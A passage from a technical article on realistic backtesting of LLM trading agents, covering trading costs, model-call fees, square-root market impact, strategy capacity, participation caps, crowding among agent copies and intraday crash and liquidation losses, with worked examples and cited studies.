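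These methods are worth using for small stocks, old data and markets without good quote records, where spreads are wide enough to stand out from the noise. For large US stocks today, it's more accurate to record the live bid and ask for a couple of weeks and use the average spread.

### Commissions, taxes and default settings

Many US retail brokers no longer charge commissions on stock trades. For those that do, the minimum fee matters most for small accounts. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, charged their simulated agents the rates of the broker Moomoo, which were $0.0049 a share with a minimum of $0.99 an order. At those rates, if the hypothetical agent has $100,000 and buys $5,000 of a $100 stock, it pays the minimum, which is about 2 basis points of the order. If it has $10,000, its orders shrink to $500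 and the minimum is about 20 basis points. Its 1,008 orders a year then cost $998, or about 10% of its capital.

Split-adjusted prices also distort per-share fees. If a backtest buys $5,000 of a stock at an adjusted $40 when the real price was $400, it counts 125 shares instead of 12.5 and charges ten times the correct fee.

Taxes can exceed all other trading costs. Buyers of most UK shares pay a duty of 0.5%. The agent buys 25.2 times its capital a year, so on those shares the duty would cost 12.6% of capital annually.

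A researcher who doesn't set trading costs gets the backtesting program's defaults. Two popular Python programs, Backtrader and backtesting.py, charge no commission, spread or slippage unless the user sets one, according to their documentation. Zipline, also a Python program, charges 5 basis points of slippage and a commission of a tenth of a cent per share by default. The same strategy can therefore return 2.5 percentage points a year less in Zipline than in the other two.

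### What costs did to published strategies

Yao and Zheng show the effect with ten large US stocks and four strategies, tested from January 2023 to June 2024. The first strategy buys and holds all ten stocks. The second holds a stock while its short-term average price is above its longer-term average. The third is a fixed scoring formula that combines trend, momentum, recent large price jumps and the VIX, an index of expected market volatility. They call it an "LLM-proxy", but it doesn't use a language model. The fourth is the same formula without the price jumps. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the cost at which each strategy falls behind buying and holding.

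| Strategy | Return, no costs | At 10 bp | At 25 bp | Falls behind at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 120% | 120% | 120% | |
| Moving average | 124% | 110% | 90% | 3 bp |
| Scoring formula | 147% | 131% | 108% | 17 bp |
| Formula without jumps | 135% | 116% | 90% | 8 bp |

All four made a lot of money because these ten stocks more than doubled on average in a strong market. Measured against a zero return, every strategy's break-even cost would look comfortable, but compared with buying and holding, the moving-average rule had a margin of only 3 basis points. Eighteen months of data on ten famous stocks can't show which rule is better, and Yao and Zheng don't use it for that.

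The paper's reported turnover doesn't fit its returns. The scoring formula reportedly trades 29% of its capital a day, which at 10 basis points would lower its final wealth by about 10% over the roughly 370 trading days. Its final wealth is only 6.6% lower, which implies turnover of about 18% a day. The published average may cover the whole data set, which starts in 2020. The same check works for any strategy with returns available at two cost levels.

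*The Alpha Illusion* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the TradingAgents reproduction that Xu and colleagues cite, in which costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. This strategy had far less gross profit to begin with. If the portfolio's volatility was 20% a year, the fall corresponds to costs of about 4% a year, which is normal for an active strategy but was enough to halve such a small return. With only a year of data, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 1, so neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The difference between them is more reliable because market luck affects both in the same way.

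Zhang tried to measure the effect of deducting costs by comparing the Sharpe ratios in papers' abstracts and conclusions. The median was 1.62 for the 11 papers that deduct costs and 3.46 for the two that don't, but Zhang doesn't treat the difference as evidence.

The best evidence comes from finance research that predates these agents. In *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and Their Trading Costs* (2016), Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov deducted estimated effective spreads from the returns of 23 anomalies, patterns in past stock returns that seemed to offer extra profit. Most anomalies that replaced less than half the portfolio a month still made a significant profit when the trading was designed to save costs, but few of the faster ones did. The hypothetical agent replaces its whole portfolio about twice a month, far above that threshold. Much of the data comes from decades when spreads were much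 wider, so the threshold should be higher for large stocks now.

Andrew Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, addressed that objection by studying the period since the early 2000s, when electronic trading had narrowed spreads. They also measured returns after each anomaly's publication, when other investors could already be trading on it. Across 204 anomalies, the average expected return after spreads was 0.04% a month. The strongest anomalies earned at most 0.10% a month after Chen and Velikov adjusted for the luck involved in picking winners. Net returns were low despite the narrower spreads because gross profits had shrunk as well.

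Novy-Marx and Velikov found that the most effective way to reduce trading costs was to set stricter requirements for buying a stock than for keeping it. A trading agent can follow the same rule by selling only when its assessment of a stock has clearly worsened. If that cut the hypothetical agent's annual turnover from 50.4 to 30, it would save about 2% a year at a cost of 10 basis points per unit of turnover. Its net return would rise as long as its gross return fell by less than that.

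The break-even cost is also a quick check on very high reported returns. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes StockGPT, a model trained on sequences of daily returns, whose portfolio earned 119% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 6.5. Each day the portfolio buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sells short the lowest tenth, with equal amounts in each stock. If it replaced everything daily, with a dollar long and a dollar short per dollar of capital, it would trade about 1,000 times its capital a year and break even at 12 basis points. Some stocks will stay in the portfolio from one day to the next, which raises the break-even cost. But equal weighting puts as much money into a tiny company as into Apple, and for many tiny companies half the spread is well above 12 basis points.

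### What the model calls cost

A strategy run by an AI agent also has to cover the model's fees, which are usually charged per token of text that the model reads and writes. These fees depend on how often the agent calls the model, and hardly at all on how much money it manages.

In *MemTrial* (2026), an agent that drafts each portfolio decision eight times with the small model gpt-4.1-mini costs about $0.05 per decision on one benchmark and $0.005 on another with shorter prompts. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), agents search the web and forecast about seven prediction markets per round, at $0.02 to $0.30 a round depending on which 2025 model they use. Agents that trade within the day call their models far more often. One model tested in *LiveOption* (2026) made 9,082 calls over 102 trading days to trade options on the day they expired. That is about 89 calls a day, each with about 6,900 input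 tokens and 3,400 output tokens. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), 3,505 accounts trading cryptocurrency with their users' money made 7.5 million calls in 21 days, or about 100 per account per day.

If the hypothetical agent uses the seven roles defined in *TradingAgents* (2024), with one call per role for each of 20 stocks a day, it makes 140 calls a day and 35,280 a year. These calls cost $353 a year at one cent each, or $3,528 at ten cents. The next table shows these amounts alongside the other costs, as a share of capital per year. The commission is Moomoo's, for shares priced at $100.

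| Capital | 5 bp per trade | Commission | Calls at $0.01 | Calls at $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.5% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 35% |
| $100,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| $1 million | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.04% | 0.35% |
| $100 million | 2.5% | 0.25% | under 0.001% | 0.004% |

With calls at ten cents, the agent loses money on any account below about $20,000, even though its trading decisions earn 25% a year before costs. A subscription to news or market data works the same way, and $50 a month is 6% of a $10,000 account. (For the largest accounts the 5 basis points are too low, because impact grows with the order.)

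Spending more on a model is worthwhile only if the extra return exceeds the extra cost. Chen and Wang (2026) tested this in *The Price of Thought* by raising the reasoning effort of three models while keeping the information, prompts and portfolio rules the same. Each model ranked 100 large US stocks on 241 days in 2024. The portfolio bought the top ten, sold the bottom ten short, held them for five days and paid 10 basis points on every trade. Chen and Wang set the smallest worthwhile improvement at 0.25 basis points a day, or $2.50 a day on $100,000. None of the nine comparisons between low and baseline reasoning established a gain that large.

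The uncertainty was wide, so a useful gain remains possible in most of the nine cases. In one repeated test, with company names hidden in the news, the DeepSeek model's portfolio did 9 basis points a day worse with low reasoning than with none. The study used small, cheap models, and the result may not hold for stronger ones.

Backtesting an agent that uses a language model also incurs model fees. Li and colleagues paid $198.24 to run the agent FinAgent through one of their long tests and $31.79 to run another agent, FinMem, both on GPT-4o mini. But FinMem traded much more and paid five to nine times as much in commissions relative to its capital. An accurate comparison of two agents has to include both model fees and commissions.

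### Borrowing and funding

Some costs grow with the time a position stays open. An agent that invests 150% of its capital borrows the extra 50%, and at an interest rate of 6% that loan costs 3% of its capital a year. An agent that sells short has to borrow the shares and pay the lender a fee. The fee is usually well under 1% a year for large companies, but it can reach tens of percent for heavily shorted stocks. Sometimes the broker has no shares to lend. A rule that shorts companies after bad news will often pick these hard-to-borrow stocks.

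Crypto agents often trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Most of the newer accounts in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* trade them, mainly with $10,000 of simulated money. When the contract's price is above the coin's, holders of long positions pay a regular funding fee to holders of short positions, and when it is below, shorts pay longs. A common baseline is 0.01% every eight hours, or about 11% of the position's value a year. At that rate, an agent that stays long with three times its capital would pay about 33% of its capital a year. Daily closes don't include these payments, so the backtest also needs the exchange's past funding rates.

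## Charging for market impact and finding the strategy's capacity

Most of the charges so far are the same per dollar for any order size, so at 5 basis points the hypothetical agent keeps 22.5% a year whether it has $100,000 or $1 billion. But with $1 billion, each order would be a quarter of the stock's daily volume, and sellers won't supply that many shares at the opening price.

A large buy order raises the price partly because it uses up the cheapest shares on offer. It's less obvious why the price then stays up, since every trade has a seller as well as a buyer. *Order flow and price formation* (Lillo, 2021) gives three explanations. Other traders may take the buying as a sign that the buyer knows something and raise their estimates of the stock's value. The buyer may have forecast a rise that was coming anyway, in which case the order didn't cause it. Or the extra demand may push up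 the price mechanically, whether or not anyone has new information.

Historical prices already include the moves a strategy tries to forecast, but not the moves its own orders would have caused. *Market Impact* (Said, 2022) defines impact as the difference between the price path after an order and the path the price would have taken without it, and nobody can observe both. Live trading records contain the first path, while historical closes contain only the second because the simulated order never reached the market. Simulated markets whose other traders react to each order can generate both, but they are only as realistic as those traders. A backtest on historical prices therefore needs an impact formula fitted to real orders.

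### The square-root law

The best-supported formula is the square-root law:

impact = c × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Impact here is the average price move, in the order's direction, from the start of a parent order to its end. The constant c is usually close to 1. With c = 1, an order for 1% of the daily volume moves a stock with 2% daily volatility by 0.2%. An order for 4% moves it by 0.4%, so quadrupling the order size only doubles the impact.

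The formula doesn't include the time taken to trade. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, compare two orders of equal size, one executed at 0.1% of market volume and the other at 1%. Under the law, both have essentially the same impact. This suits a daily backtest, which has no record of how an order would have been spread over the day.

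One explanation of the square root assumes that many people would sell at some price but haven't posted an order. Few of them would sell near the current price, and the number of shares they would sell at each higher price grows in proportion to its distance from the current price. If 1,000 shares are available within one cent of the current price, 4,000 are available within two cents and 9,000 within three. A buyer who wants four times as many shares then has to move the price twice as far.

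The law gives the price impact at the end of the order, and the average cost per share is lower. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, found that traders on the Tokyo Stock Exchange work their parent orders at a nearly even pace. The price has made half of its final move when a quarter of the order is done (√0.25 = 0.5), and 71% when half is done. The average of √x between 0 and 1 is two thirds, so the average cost per share is two thirds of the final move. In Said's model the ratio is 1 ÷ (1 + exponent), which gives one half if impact is linear. An order that fills entirely in one auction costs the full move, because every share trades at the final price.

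### The evidence

Older studies mostly used the orders of a single firm, and their estimates of the impact exponent ranged from 0.4 to 0.7, where 0.5 means that impact grows with the square root of order size. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used every order on the Tokyo exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes that identify the accounts. They counted an account's consecutive market orders in the same direction on one day as one parent order. They kept stocks with more than 100,000 such orders and treated the periods before and after a change in the trading system separately, which gave 2,299 stock samples.

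The average exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071 across samples. Sato and Kanazawa simulated prices that obey an exact square root and estimated the exponent in the same way. The simulated exponents also averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. The method therefore slightly underestimates the exponent, and nearly all the variation between stocks is noise. For 1,293 active accounts, counted separately in each stock, the average was 0.493, although the individual estimates varied much more.

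Maitrier and colleagues used the same exchange's data to study the small orders that make up a parent order. They found that a small order's impact grows with the square root of its size, then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the time since it traded. Adding up these impacts gives the square-root law for the parent order. If N equal orders arrive at a steady pace, the remaining impacts are proportional to 1/√1, 1/√2 and so on up to 1/√N, which add up to about 2√N. Multiplying by the square root of each order's size makes the total impact proportional to the square root of the parent order's size.

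Maitrier and colleagues also shuffled the account codes at random among the real market orders and built parent orders from the shuffled codes. No trader had decided to place these parent orders, yet their impact followed the same curve. They conclude that impact is essentially mechanical and doesn't depend on what the trader knows. An AI agent therefore pays for impact even when it trades on useless signals.

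The evidence from the US is weaker but more recent. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) studied Apple's stock over 178 trading days from December 2024 to August 2025. The public data doesn't identify traders, so Vasaikar inferred parent orders from stretches of at least a minute in which buying or selling clearly dominated. The first 20 days gave 1,012 parent orders, with an estimated exponent of 0.50 and c of 0.69. The 95% interval for the exponent was 0.32 to 0.66, which rules out a linear law.

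Such stretches can contain the orders of several traders who happened to be buying at once. Other researchers had found that inferring parent orders this way roughly doubles c, so Vasaikar also reports a corrected value of 0.34, which is the original estimate divided by two. Maitrier's shuffled orders, which were built differently, needed no correction. The true value for Apple may lie anywhere between the corrected and uncorrected estimates. The fit also uses averages for four size groups, which correspond to orders of roughly 0.14% to 0.66% of daily volume, well below the 2.5% that the hypothetical agent trades with $100 million.

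Sato and Kanazawa's average c was 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across accounts, but they measured volatility as the day's range, from high to low. For a price that moves at random, that range averages about 1.6 times the standard deviation, so their 0.84 corresponds to as much as 1.3 in the units used here, or somewhat less because the range leaves out overnight moves. Together, these studies make c = 1 a reasonable middle value, though c could be much higher or lower.

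Researchers disagree about what causes the law. Bonart (2026) derives it from the fact that price changes are hard to predict, both with and without any one trader's orders. Bouchaud and colleagues object that market participants would then have to infer from anonymous orders who is trading, which they consider implausible. On one reading of Bonart's argument, an order placed long after the trader's previous one should not follow the law. Trades by Bouchaud and colleagues' firm don't seem to support this, though the researchers say the question needs another look. For now, there is no good reason to exempt an agent that trades rarely from the law in a backtest.

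### Where the law is in doubt

**Very small orders.** *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) studied 7.7 million parent orders that US institutions placed between 2007 and 2010. The square-root law fitted impact well for orders between 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Between 0.01% and 0.1%, impact was closer to linear, and below 0.01% it leveled off at a value above zero. The paper attributes this floor to other investors trading in the same direction on the same day. On days when the data contained only one parent order for a stock, the square-root law fitted almost perfectly.

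With $100,000, the hypothetical agent's orders are 0.0025% of daily volume, far below the range where the law has solid support. The law gives a cost of 0.3% a year, compared with about 0.04% if impact were linear below 0.1% of volume, so the choice of formula hardly matters for an account this small. A $5,000 order that fills at once probably costs even less in impact, since Maitrier and colleagues found that the price moves only after such an order has traded.

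Almgren, Thum and colleagues (2005), in *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact*, analyzed 29,509 orders that Citigroup executed in S&P 500 stocks between December 2001 and June 2003, each at least 0.25% of the stock's daily volume. They split impact into a permanent part, proportional to the size of the order, and a temporary part, proportional to a power of the trading speed. They estimated that power at 0.600, with a standard error of 0.038, and rejected the square root, a power of 0.5.

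This doesn't directly contradict the Tokyo result, because Almgren's exponent relates the temporary part of the impact to trading speed, while Sato and Kanazawa's relates the whole price move to order size. In practice, the two formulas differ on whether trading more slowly reduces the cost. In one of Almgren's examples, buying 10% of IBM's daily volume costs 32 basis points over a tenth of a day's trading and 18 over half a day, while the square-root law with c = 1 gives 33 in both cases. For the hypothetical agent's $5 million order, spread over half a day's volume, Almgren's formula gives about 8 basis points (if the company's shares outstanding equal 200 days of volume), while the square-root law gives 21. For this order, Almgren's formula therefore gives roughly the same cost as a square-root law with a c of about 0.36.

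A trader can't measure market impact reliably from a handful of trades. Almgren's formulas typically explain less than 1% of the variation in the cost of single orders, because the stock's ordinary price movements are much larger than the impact. A trader who spreads each order over half a day would need a few hundred orders to measure a cost of 21 basis points to within 5.

**Temporary and permanent impact.** Most studies find that the price peaks near the end of a parent order and then falls back. Said calls the permanent part of the impact controversial, and according to Bouchaud and colleagues it is close to zero for orders that carry no information. Almgren and colleagues measured it half an hour after the last trade, when an impact that fades over days would still look permanent. *Trading with Concave Price Impact and Impact Decay*, which fits models to orders from the hedge fund Capital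 Fund Management, generally gets the best results from a model with one fast and one slow decay, each close to a square root.

What a backtest should charge for a round trip depends on whether market impact fades. Suppose a linear impact lifts a stock from $100.00 to $100.30 during a purchase, so the agent pays $100.15 on average. If the rise never fades, selling takes the price from $100.30 back to $100.00. The agent receives $100.15 on average, and the round trip costs nothing. If the rise fades before the sale, selling takes the price from $100.00 to $99.70. The agent receives $99.85 on average, and the round trip costs 30 cents a share. Charging each order its full impact assumes that earlier impact has faded, which is reasonable for an agent that sells after ten trading days. An agent that buys the same stock several days running still faces what remains of its earlier impact, so it's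 safer to treat those purchases as one larger order.

Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) uses a linear model, in which every share moves the price by the same amount, known as Kyle's lambda. Almgren and Neil Chriss also used linear impact in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (2000), which works out how to balance the cost of trading quickly against the risk of waiting. Linear models are easy to solve, but they extrapolate badly. A line fitted to orders of 0.1% of daily volume predicts 100 times the impact for orders of 10%, compared with 10 times under the square-root law. Sato and Kanazawa also warn that lambda underestimates the liquidity available to large traders.

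### What impact costs the hypothetical agent

With $100 million, each order is worth $5 million, or 2.5% of the stock's $200 million daily volume. With c = 1, the final move is the square root of 0.025 times the daily volatility of 200 basis points, or 31.6 basis points. The average cost is two thirds of that, or 21.1 basis points per dollar traded. The agent trades 50.4 times its capital in a year, so impact costs it 10.6% a year. The other costs, at 5 basis points, come to 2.5%. Together, these costs reduce the original 25% to 11.9%.

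| Capital | Order | Share of daily volume | Average impact cost | Impact per year | Net return | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $5,000 | 0.0025% | 0.7 bp | 0.3% | 22.1% | $22,000 |
| $1 million | $50,000 | 0.025% | 2.1 bp | 1.1% | 21.4% | $214,000 |
| $10 million | $500,000 | 0.25% | 6.7 bp | 3.4% | 19.1% | $1.9 million |
| $100 million | $5 million | 2.5% | 21.1 bp | 10.6% | 11.9% | $11.9 million |
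| $200 million | $10 million | 5% | 29.8 bp | 15.0% | 7.5% | $14.9 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million | 25% | 66.7 bp | 33.6% | −11.1% | −$111 million |

The yearly impact cost is 10.6% times the square root of the capital in units of $100 million. Setting it equal to the 22.5% return that remains after other costs gives 4.48 units, so the strategy's capacity, the capital at which its net return reaches zero, is about $450 million.

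The agent's owner would want to stop adding capital well before that. Profit in dollars peaks at about $200 million and then falls, because each extra dollar raises the cost of all the other trades. At $300 million the agent earns $12.2 million, hardly more than at $100 million. With a square-root cost, the peak always comes at four ninths of the break-even capital. If an index fund would have earned 10%, the agent is worthwhile only up to about $140 million.

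All of this depends heavily on c. The yearly cost is proportional to c, but the capacity is proportional to 1/c², so halving c quadruples it:

| c | Impact per year at $100 million | Net return at $100 million | Profit peaks at | Net return is zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% | 11.9% | $200 million | $450 million |
| 0.69 (Apple, uncorrected) | 7.3% | 15.1% | $420 million | $940 million |
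| 0.5 | 5.3% | 17.2% | $800 million | $1.8 billion |
| 0.34 (Apple, corrected) | 3.6% | 18.9% | $1.7 billion | $3.9 billion |

The largest figures aren't believable. With c = 0.34 and $3.9 billion, each order would be 97% of the stock's daily volume, but the evidence for the law covers orders only up to about 10%. This agent reaches 10% of volume at $400 million of capital, so any capacity estimate above that is unreliable, whatever the value of c. Bucci and colleagues found that impact stopped growing above 10%, but they attributed this to traders who buy more when the price happens to fall.

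For other strategies, it's easier to start from the profit margin per dollar traded. The agent makes 49.6 basis points before costs and pays 5 in other costs, so it breaks even when impact costs 44.6 basis points. Rearranging the law gives the break-even order as a share of daily volume:

share = (1.5 × margin ÷ (c × daily volatility))²

Here that is (1.5 × 44.6 ÷ 200)², or 11.2% of daily volume. If the agent earned the same 25% a year while holding each stock for twenty days instead of ten, its margin would roughly double and its capacity would more than quadruple, at least in theory. This is the main reason slow strategies can hold far more money than fast ones.

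The agent's stocks all trade $200 million a day, but in a real portfolio volume varies from stock to stock. The same order costs 3.2 times as much in a stock that trades $20 million a day, so a backtest should compute the charge separately for each stock. It should use average volume and volatility over the days before the trade, since an agent can't know at the open how much will trade that day. In a crash, an order costs far more than a charge based on these averages.

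### Participation caps and partial fills

Many simulators also limit each order to a share of trading volume, called the participation cap. The rule in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* fills each order up to the cap times that period's volume and cancels the rest. With the paper's settings, the cap rarely affects a $100,000 account but does affect a $30 million one.

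Suppose the hypothetical agent has $100 million and can trade at most 1% of a stock's daily volume. It tries to buy $5 million of a stock but can buy only $2 million. If the simulator cancels the rest, and the same happens with every position, each is 40% of its intended size and the other 60% of the account stays in cash. The gross return falls from 25% to 10%, and after impact and other costs about 6.3% remains, plus interest on the cash. If the simulator carries the rest over to the next day, the agent needs three days to build the position and three to sell it, and it misses part of the stock's move in the meantime.

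In either case, the backtest has to compute returns from the shares the agent actually holds. If it uses the weights the agent requested, the cap has no effect on the result. The agent also needs to see its actual holdings before its next decision, or it will try to sell shares it never bought.

A backtest with a cap still needs an impact charge. An order just below a 1% cap costs about 13 basis points on average in a stock with 2% volatility, and a simulator with only a cap would fill it for free. The cap is useful mainly because it keeps orders within the sizes where evidence supports the impact formula. If the cap often limits orders, the account is too large for the strategy as designed.

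### A fill rule that needs only daily data

Wang combines these pieces in rta-bench-1, a benchmark for LLM trading agents that replays three periods of the US stock market. Every order fills at the next day's open, and each fill costs:

5 bp + 0.1 × overnight gap + daily volatility × √(order ÷ average daily volume)

No order may exceed 1% of the stock's average daily volume. The rule needs only opening prices, closing prices and volumes.

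Suppose a stock has 2% volatility and $200 million of daily volume, closes at $100 and opens at $101, and an agent buys $500,000 of it. The order is 0.25% of daily volume, so it is within the cap. The flat charge is 5 basis points, a tenth of the 1% gap adds 10, and the square-root term adds 200 × √0.0025 = 10. The total is 25 basis points, so the order fills at about $101.25. A sale under the same conditions would fill at about $100.75.

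The square-root term has c = 1 and no two-thirds discount, which is consistent with filling the whole order at a single opening price. For a small account, the gap charge matters much more than this term. If overnight moves in the agent's stocks average 0.8%, a $5,000 order costs 5 + 8 + 1 = 14 basis points, or about 7% a year at the hypothetical agent's turnover. A small account probably pays less than that in the opening auction, so the rule is cautious, and staying profitable under it is harder than under a flat charge of 5 basis points. The hypothetical agent would reach the 1% cap at $40 million.

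### How much money real strategies can hold

Published estimates of capacity vary enormously. The well-studied value strategy buys stocks that are cheap relative to the company's accounts and shorts expensive ones. Estimates of its break-even size range from millions of dollars to $83 billion in the US alone.

The $83 billion comes from *Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2012). The paper used nearly a trillion dollars of live trades by one large investment manager in 19 countries from 1998 to 2011, and compared the price of each trade with the price when the manager's model called for it. The costs were less than a tenth of what earlier studies had suggested. In the US, the break-even size was $52 billion for momentum, which buys recent winners and sells recent losers short, and $9 billion for short-term reversal, which trades much faster and bets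 that last month's losers will recover. A later version, *Trading Costs* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2018), extended the data to $1.7 trillion of trades over 19 years and again found costs about a tenth of earlier estimates.

Patton and Weller (2018), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, reached a much more pessimistic result without using trade data. They compared what 4,267 US mutual funds earned from their exposure to each strategy between 1970 and 2016 with what the strategy earned on paper. The gap was 7.2% to 7.6% a year for momentum, which is most of its profit, and 2.6% to 4.1% for value. *Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo* (2019), an early version of Chen and Velikov's study of 204 anomalies, also found only tiny profits after paying the spread. Those profits are an upper limit, because selling short costs another 10 to 20 basis points a month.

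Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Frazzini and colleagues measured the execution costs of a single skilled trader, while Patton and Weller measured everything that keeps a typical fund from matching a paper portfolio. They attribute about half of the momentum gap to the funds' inability to sell short. Avoiding the smallest stocks accounts for about 1% a year, and some of the gap comes from funds not following the textbook version of the strategy. An agent that only buys large stocks, and whose backtest does the same, avoids most of these problems.

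The earlier high estimates have a different weakness. According to Patton and Weller, such studies typically measure the impact of small trades and extrapolate it to large portfolios, or ignore impact altogether. For the hypothetical agent, a linear extrapolation from the impact measured at $1 million of capital would put the break-even point at $21 million instead of $450 million.

The low estimates have their own bias, because a manager may record low costs simply by trading when trading is cheap. Frazzini and colleagues checked this by looking at the first purchases made with new clients' money in funds that have to follow a benchmark, where the manager had little choice about what to buy. The costs were the same. This is a good test, but the manager still isn't typical. Frazzini and Israel worked at AQR, an investment firm that runs strategies of this kind, and Moskowitz consulted for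 it. A firm that large has its own trading algorithms and can take up to three days to complete an order.

The developer of an AI agent rarely has any of that. A backtest of an agent that sends market orders through a retail broker should use c = 1 or more, and c = 0.5 makes sense only for someone who already has records of low execution costs. Below about $1 million of capital the choice makes little difference, since even at c = 1 the charge for this fast-trading agent is only about 1% a year.

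### Many agents, one order

All these calculations assume that the agent trades alone. Bucci and colleagues tested how the impacts of several parent orders in the same stock on the same day add up. The best fit came from adding up the orders, with buys positive and sells negative, and then taking the square root of the total. Impact depends on the net amount, regardless of how many investors it comes from.

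Suppose 1,000 people each give $100,000 to copies of the hypothetical agent, and each copy buys $5,000 of the same stock on the same day. In a backtest of one account, the market impact is 0.7 basis points of the amount traded, or 0.3% a year. But the copies together buy $5 million, so the impact is 21 basis points, or 10.6% a year, the same as for a single $100 million account. If Robinhood's 150,000 AI accounts all made the same trades, they would reach the agent's break-even point of $450 million with $3,000 each.

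The copies don't all make the same trades, because customers use different models and instructions, and even copies of one model disagree. In Wang's benchmark, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. But partial overlap is still expensive, because impact grows with the square root of the total order size. If only a quarter of the 1,000 copies place the same order, each still pays half the impact cost it would pay if all of them did.

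Different models can also crowd into the same stocks. Wang tested six models, and the five that traded regularly all favored the stocks with the best news. In one live fleet, agents bought the same token within an hour. Spreading such orders over the day wouldn't reduce their impact much if Bouchaud and colleagues are right that impact depends on the total amount traded and not on the speed of trading.

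A company that offers one agent to many customers should therefore test it with the combined capital of all the accounts that will run it. An individual customer usually doesn't know that total, and can only rerun the test with 10 or 100 times the capital to see whether a profit remains.

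## Adding the losses that daily closes and short histories miss

Spreads, fees and market impact take a little from every trade, so even a short backtest can account for them. Crashes may be years apart, but one can take a third of the account, or all of it if the agent trades with borrowed money. Most short backtests contain no crash. Even when the data includes one, a backtest on daily closes can miss the loss because the worst prices often last only minutes. The usual cost formulas also understate the cost of selling in a crash, when most buyers have withdrawn.

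### Between two closes

Suppose an agent puts up $10,000 as collateral for a $50,000 cryptocurrency position, which is five-times leverage. The price falls 22% during the day, then recovers and closes down 3%. The backtest multiplies the 3% by five and records a 15% loss.

A live account would have lost almost everything. Exchanges require a minimum amount of collateral behind each position, called the maintenance margin, and liquidate (sell) the position when its collateral drops to that minimum. If the margin is 1% of the position's value, the exchange sells after the price falls 19.2%, when $404 of the $10,000 remains. Fees and slippage usually use up the rest. The agent no longer has a position when the price recovers.

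For a long position with leverage L and maintenance margin m, the fall that triggers liquidation is:

fall = (1/L − m) ÷ (1 − m)

With a 1% margin, that is 32.7% at three-times leverage, 19.2% at five and 9.1% at ten.

Closing prices show only about half of the days on which the price touches the liquidation level. If the price moves at random, then once it touches that level it is equally likely to end the day above or below it, so the chance of touching the level during the day is twice the chance of closing beyond it.

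In crashes, prices often close well above the day's low. The first row of the table comes from *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. For silver, the fall over the day comes from the Bank for International Settlements' (BIS) *Boom and bust of the recent silver and gold rush* (2026), and the low comes from Stock News' *BIS Exposes Causes Behind Silver's 36% Intraday Flash Crash*.

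| Day | Market | At the low | At the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 6, 2010 | Dow Jones Industrial Average | −9.2% | −3.2% |
| March 18, 2020 | S&P 500 | −9.8% | −5.2% |
| January 30, 2026 | Silver | −36% | about −30% |

At ten-times leverage, a backtest on closes would show losses of 32% and 52% on the first two days. A real position with a 1% margin would have been liquidated on both days.

Adding each day's open, high and low to the data captures much of the loss that daily closes miss. If the open is already past the liquidation price, the backtest closes the position at the open. If only the low is past it, the backtest closes the position at the liquidation price, minus a charge for slippage. Stop-loss orders, which turn into market orders to sell once the price falls to a set level, need the same treatment.

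Daily data doesn't show the order of price moves within a day. Suppose an agent buys a stock at the open for $100, with a stop-loss at $95 and an order to take profits at $105. The day's low is $94 and its high is $106. The trade either made 5% or lost 5%, depending on whether the stock reached $105 or $95 first. The cautious convention is to assume it reached the stop first, but running the test under both assumptions is more informative. If the strategy makes money only under the favorable one, the researcher needs minute-by-minute prices.

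Portfolios have a similar problem. Suppose an account holds two stocks in equal amounts, and one falls 10% in the morning and recovers before the other falls 10% in the afternoon. Adding the two lows gives a loss of 10%, although the account was never down more than 5%. For an account that only buys, the sum of the lows gives an upper limit on the loss. If the account also sells short, the calculation needs the highs of the stocks it has sold short.

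A stop-loss order can also fill well below its stop price. Procter & Gamble traded at about $61.65 at 2:40 p.m. on May 6, 2010, and at $39.37 seven minutes later. A stop at $55 would have become a market order during that fall and could have filled anywhere down to the low.

Some recorded lows apply to only one exchange. On November 21, 2026, bitcoin fell to C$24,250 on the Canadian-dollar market of the crypto exchange Kraken, about 71% below its US-dollar price, according to Cole (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes to $17K on Kraken as Exchange Refuses to Reverse Trades*. An agent with a stop-loss order on that market could have sold for less than a third of the coin's value, while the same agent on another exchange would have lost nothing. The low can also create a false profit in a backtest, which could buy any quantity at that price and more than triple its money.

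Kraken let those trades stand, but exchanges don't always do so. After the 2010 flash crash, US exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 p.m. price, so a stop-loss order that filled 50% below that price stood. In March 2022, the London Metal Exchange suspended nickel trading and cancelled trades that had already gone through (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026, *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*). A researcher who finds a large profit or loss at an extreme price should check whether the trade stood, and should distrust any strategy whose results depend on whether it did.

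### Crashes that a short test never meets

If a crash comes on average once in ten years, a one-year test has about a 90% chance of containing none, a five-year test 59% and a ten-year test 35%. Xu and colleagues could measure the longest continuous test in ten papers on AI agents, and in eight it was shorter than 365 days.

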